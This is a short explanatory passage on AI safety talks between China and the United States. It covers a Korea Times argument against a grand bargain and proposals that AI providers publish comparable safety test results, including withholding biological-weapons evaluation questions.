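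Beijing suspects that safety talks are another way to hold back Chinese technology, and Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) therefore argues against a grand bargain. It recommends that each side learn what the other fears and how the other is responding, and that these talks be kept separate from the trade dispute.

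Providers could supply some of that information without a treaty by publishing comparable test results. The same article cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. For biological weapons, providers should publish their test methods and the model's scores but not the questions, which could reveal to an attacker which steps matter most.
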